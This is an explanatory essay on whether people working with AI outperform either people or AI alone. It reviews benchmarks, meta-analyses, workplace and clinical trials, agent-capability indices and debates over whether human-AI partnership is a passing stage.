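Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains what such an evaluation has to specify. It needs rules about who takes part and how much training they get, an interface that determines what the person and the model can see and do, and a method of scoring that includes limits on time and computing. The performance of a person working with model *i* is then

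$$Y = f_i(K, L),$$

where K is the amount of computing and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting L to zero gives the AI's. Researchers can also calculate how much each extra minute of human time adds.

Suppose model A scores 80 on contract review by itself and 84 with ten minutes of a lawyer's time, while model B scores 75 by itself and 90 with the lawyer. A would rank first on an ordinary leaderboard, and its developers would try to raise the 80. A law firm would prefer B, because each minute of the lawyer's time adds 1.5 points instead of 0.4. But the gain per minute would be a bad target on its own, since a developer could increase it by making the model worse at working alone, so the Stanford researchers want all three scores.

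Haupt, who leads the project with Brynjolfsson, says that by testing models only on human tasks, "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily". That overstates what benchmarks can do, because companies would still want to save on wages. But benchmarks influence what researchers work on, and they are much easier to change than the tax code. The main obstacles are practical. Human studies take time and money and are hard to reproduce, and many machine learning teams have never run them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes these problems as surmountable and similar in scale to others the field has solved.

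The Stanford team was still preparing its own evaluations when it described the idea, but *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) provides one for programming. It has 45 types of task that combine vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code with a lot of tedious implementation. Five leading AI models passed 0.67% of the tasks on their own, while 45 experienced developers passed 18.89% without AI and 31.11% with it. When developers worked with AI, the decisive idea came sometimes from the person and sometimes from the AI.

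People and AI clearly did better together here, but Luo and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that AI models rarely solved on their own. They accepted a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of examples and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. The result therefore shows that tasks where people and AI do better together existed in 2025, but not how common they are in ordinary programming. Testing newer models in the same way could show how many of these tasks remain.

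### Better than the person, or better than both?

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Human–AI synergy is a stricter standard, which requires the pair to do better than either alone. An experiment that gave people the same kind of help with two different tasks shows the difference between these outcomes.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
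|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

In the hotel task, people did better with the AI's help than alone, but worse than the AI alone. Suppose a person and the AI each judge 1,000 reviews, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on about 400 reviews and both wrong on about 120. They will disagree on the other 480, and the AI will be right on about 330 of those. Someone who always picked the right side in a disagreement would score 88% overall. To score 69% overall, a person who changes an answer only when the two disagree must pick the right side in about 290 of the 480 disagreements, or 60%. Always trusting the AI would have been right in 69% of the disagreements.

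*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23.

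The overall averages combine gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, pairs beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, as in the bird task. Pairs did worse than the better partner at choosing between fixed options, but seemed to do slightly better at creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain in creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was clear.

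More than 95% of the systems in these experiments gave the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small average gain, but three are too few to tell whether it was real. Most of this evidence is therefore about one simple arrangement, which is very different from what Licklider and Engelbart proposed. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair to pairs, because in a small experiment, whichever of the person or the AI scores higher alone will often have had some luck.

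### Trials at work

Customer support was among the first jobs in which economists measured the effect of an AI assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 support agents at a large software company. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents could ignore them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour than those without it. The company introduced the tool in stages, not at random, so the evidence is slightly weaker than that from a randomised trial. In a talk reported by Stanford (2025), Raymond emphasised that less experienced workers gained from the tool, apparently because it passed on what the best agents knew.

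The study did not test a chatbot working alone, so it could show that the tool helped the workers, but not whether workers with the tool did better than the tool would by itself. Higher productivity per worker also does not protect jobs. If agents resolve 15% more problems an hour, a company needs 13% fewer hours of work to resolve the same number of problems.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) compared doctors with AI, doctors without it, and the AI alone. The trial randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and the others scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding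 what to ask a patient, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced the doctors.

Programmers have had more mixed results. Cui and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Access to an AI code-completion tool raised the number of tasks they finished by about 26%, with a wide margin of error. By contrast, the evaluation group METR found in 2025 that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

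Both results could be right, since METR's programmers already knew their code and had less to gain. Both may also be out of date, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. Even so, METR's trial showed that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them, so surveys of satisfied users are poor evidence that it does. Neither trial compared the programmers with an agent working alone.

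### What the newest studies found

Generative AI, which writes text or makes images, has improved greatly since the experiments in the 2024 analysis, most of which used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis using only studies of generative AI and found much the same result. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people working alone. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

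That shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so human-AI pairs haven't necessarily got worse. The shortfall is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most researchers still don't test the AI by itself. The newer analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat dividing the work as an idea to test, not a proven remedy.

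AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and admit the audit was small. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so few of the results can concern models as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, finding that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The study analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's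 scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. The conversation helped, perhaps because explaining a problem or spotting a flaw in the AI's reasoning led people to the answer. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment with 1,621 people, some of whom received the AI's advice but couldn't discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it.

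Dialogue may explain why AI assistance worked in one experiment and one-way advice didn't work in the other, but the experiments also used different models, tasks and participants, and nobody randomly assigned people to dialogue or one-way advice. The contrast is a good reason to run a trial that randomly assigns half the participants to question the AI and the other half to only read its answer.

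People also differed in how well they worked with AI, a skill that only partly overlapped with answering questions alone. Those whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI did and didn't know got better answers from it, though they were no better at solving problems by themselves. Weaker solvers gained most, and the gap between strong and weak solvers shrank by about 59%. If people can learn to work well with AI, some of the disappointing results in other studies may be due to a lack of practice.

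A group of people and AI systems can also do better without any conversation between them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because doctors and AI made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. In Goh's trial, each doctor had to decide how far to trust GPT-4. A rule for combining separate diagnoses removes that decision, and so removes the main way people wasted the AI's advice.

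### Is assistance a passing stage?

Chess is the usual example of a partnership between people and computers that didn't last. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They managed the machines better than their opponents did. Programs then improved until a person who overruled one was more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. People now have very little to add even in correspondence chess, which allows computers, because nearly all games between top players end in a draw.

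The pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 suggests the same could happen in other work. If a person and an AI together do better than either one alone mainly where the person is better than the AI, such cases should become rarer as AI improves. Licklider also expected the human-computer partnership he proposed to be temporary.

AI working alone has improved fast. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra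 and Claude Opus 5.5.

The share of projects that AI completed well enough rose from one in 40 to two in five within 13 months, which makes it hard to argue that freelancers are safe because AI can't do their jobs. But someone still has to check which projects are good enough. The index also doesn't test freelancers working with the same model, who might do better than either alone or might merely accept the AI's work.

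Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its own researchers handed them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can manage, so these figures don't mean that AI could do 46% of all their work. But if the percentage doubled again, few tasks of that length would be left for a person.

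Google's figures suggest a larger role for people. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's figures, since an agent that finishes half of its tasks alone needs a person for the rest. However, the 88% is only a snapshot and doesn't measure how much each person did. It counts five minutes spent approving a change the same as two days spent redesigning it.

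A mathematician guided the agents that worked on the Cohen–Lenstra proof, so a person and AI evidently can do first-rate mathematics together. But nobody has reported whether the agents could have found the proof without him, so it doesn't establish that the two do better than AI alone. In the invariant subspace case, a model found the counterexample and people then confirmed it. Google DeepMind could measure how much an expert adds by running the same agents on similar conjectures with and without one.

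Wang and colleagues have a more general answer to the chess example. Just as programmers moved from assembly language, which is close to what the machine runs, to languages such as C and Python, they may now move from writing code to specifying what it should do and judging the result. Nobody has to specify the goal in chess, because the rules define winning, but a client who asks for a friendlier website has to decide what "friendlier" means, and part of the answer is something only she knows.

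The argument shows that some human work will probably remain, but not how much. If specifying and checking a project took a tenth of the time doing it used to take, customers would have to order ten times as many projects to keep everyone in work. Models may also get better at inferring what a client wants from the answers to a few good questions, which is one of the improvements Wang and colleagues call for.

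Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, is more concerned with timing. He and Sayash Kapoor developed the idea of "AI as normal technology". They expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, but call it "normal" because they think it will affect the economy through the same stages as earlier technologies, such as electricity. Inventors discover what is possible, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations slowly learn to use them. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors.

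In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) concluded that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In Downes's (2026) summary, the reason is that the bottlenecks are in deciding, testing and evaluating, which happen outside the laboratory. For instance, even if an AI designs a drug in an afternoon, it still takes months to see whether patients get better.

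This is a good argument against a sudden end to human work, but not against a gradual one. Companies can also adopt software much faster than factories could install motors, particularly where customers already deal with the company by text. Narayanan allows for one exception, which is that self-improving AI could cause a break with the past. He takes this seriously but doesn't expect it to make everyone redundant at once. Like Weston and Foerster, he hopes for "co-superintelligence", in which people and AI together achieve what neither could alone.

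### Weak AI or weak teamwork?

If a person improves an AI's work, that may be because the AI isn't yet good enough, and the benefit may disappear with the next model. A badly designed partnership may also keep a person from adding anything. The existing studies contain examples of both.

The programming tasks in *CentaurEval* mostly reflect limits of the AI, because Luo and colleagues chose them for that purpose. The projects that Fable 5.2 still fails on the Remote Labor Index also mostly reflect the AI's limits. The medical trial looks more like a failure of teamwork. The doctors had access to GPT-4 but received no special training in how to use it, and their scores barely changed. In the hotel experiment, the AI was better at the task than the people, but the people made the final decision. An AI that sent people only the reviews it was unsure about might have done better, if people were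 any good at judging those.

Better design won't make every partnership between a person and an AI work, as the redesigned display for checking agents showed. Some errors are hard to see however clearly the agent lays out its steps, because the user doesn't know enough or has misunderstood the task.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary both the model and the design of the partnership in one experiment, with the same tasks and comparable people. Most studies vary only one. The table uses invented scores to show how the results might look, with people working alone scoring 65.

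| Model | AI alone | With a person, usual design | With a person, improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 70 | 78 |
| Newer | 85 | 82 | 90 |

With the improved design, people still add five points to the newer model's score. Someone who tested only the usual design would conclude that people had become a hindrance, since with that design they raise the older model's score by ten points but lower the newer one's by three. If the newer model's score with the improved design were 84 instead of 90, the best available design would no longer help, and the sceptics would have a strong case for that task. A company would still have to decide whether five points are worth a salary. They probably are for cancer diagnoses, but probably not for captions on holiday photographs.

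Most experiments also end within hours, too soon to detect the decline in skill that most worries Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that current agents leave people to check the output without giving them the means to do it, and that long use of automation weakens the skills that checking requires. If so, a partnership that performs excellently in its first week could be worthless after two years. Researchers could test this by planting errors in an agent's work at intervals over many months and counting how many its users catch. To see whether a different design preserves the skill, they would need a second group whose agent makes people work through some cases themselves first.
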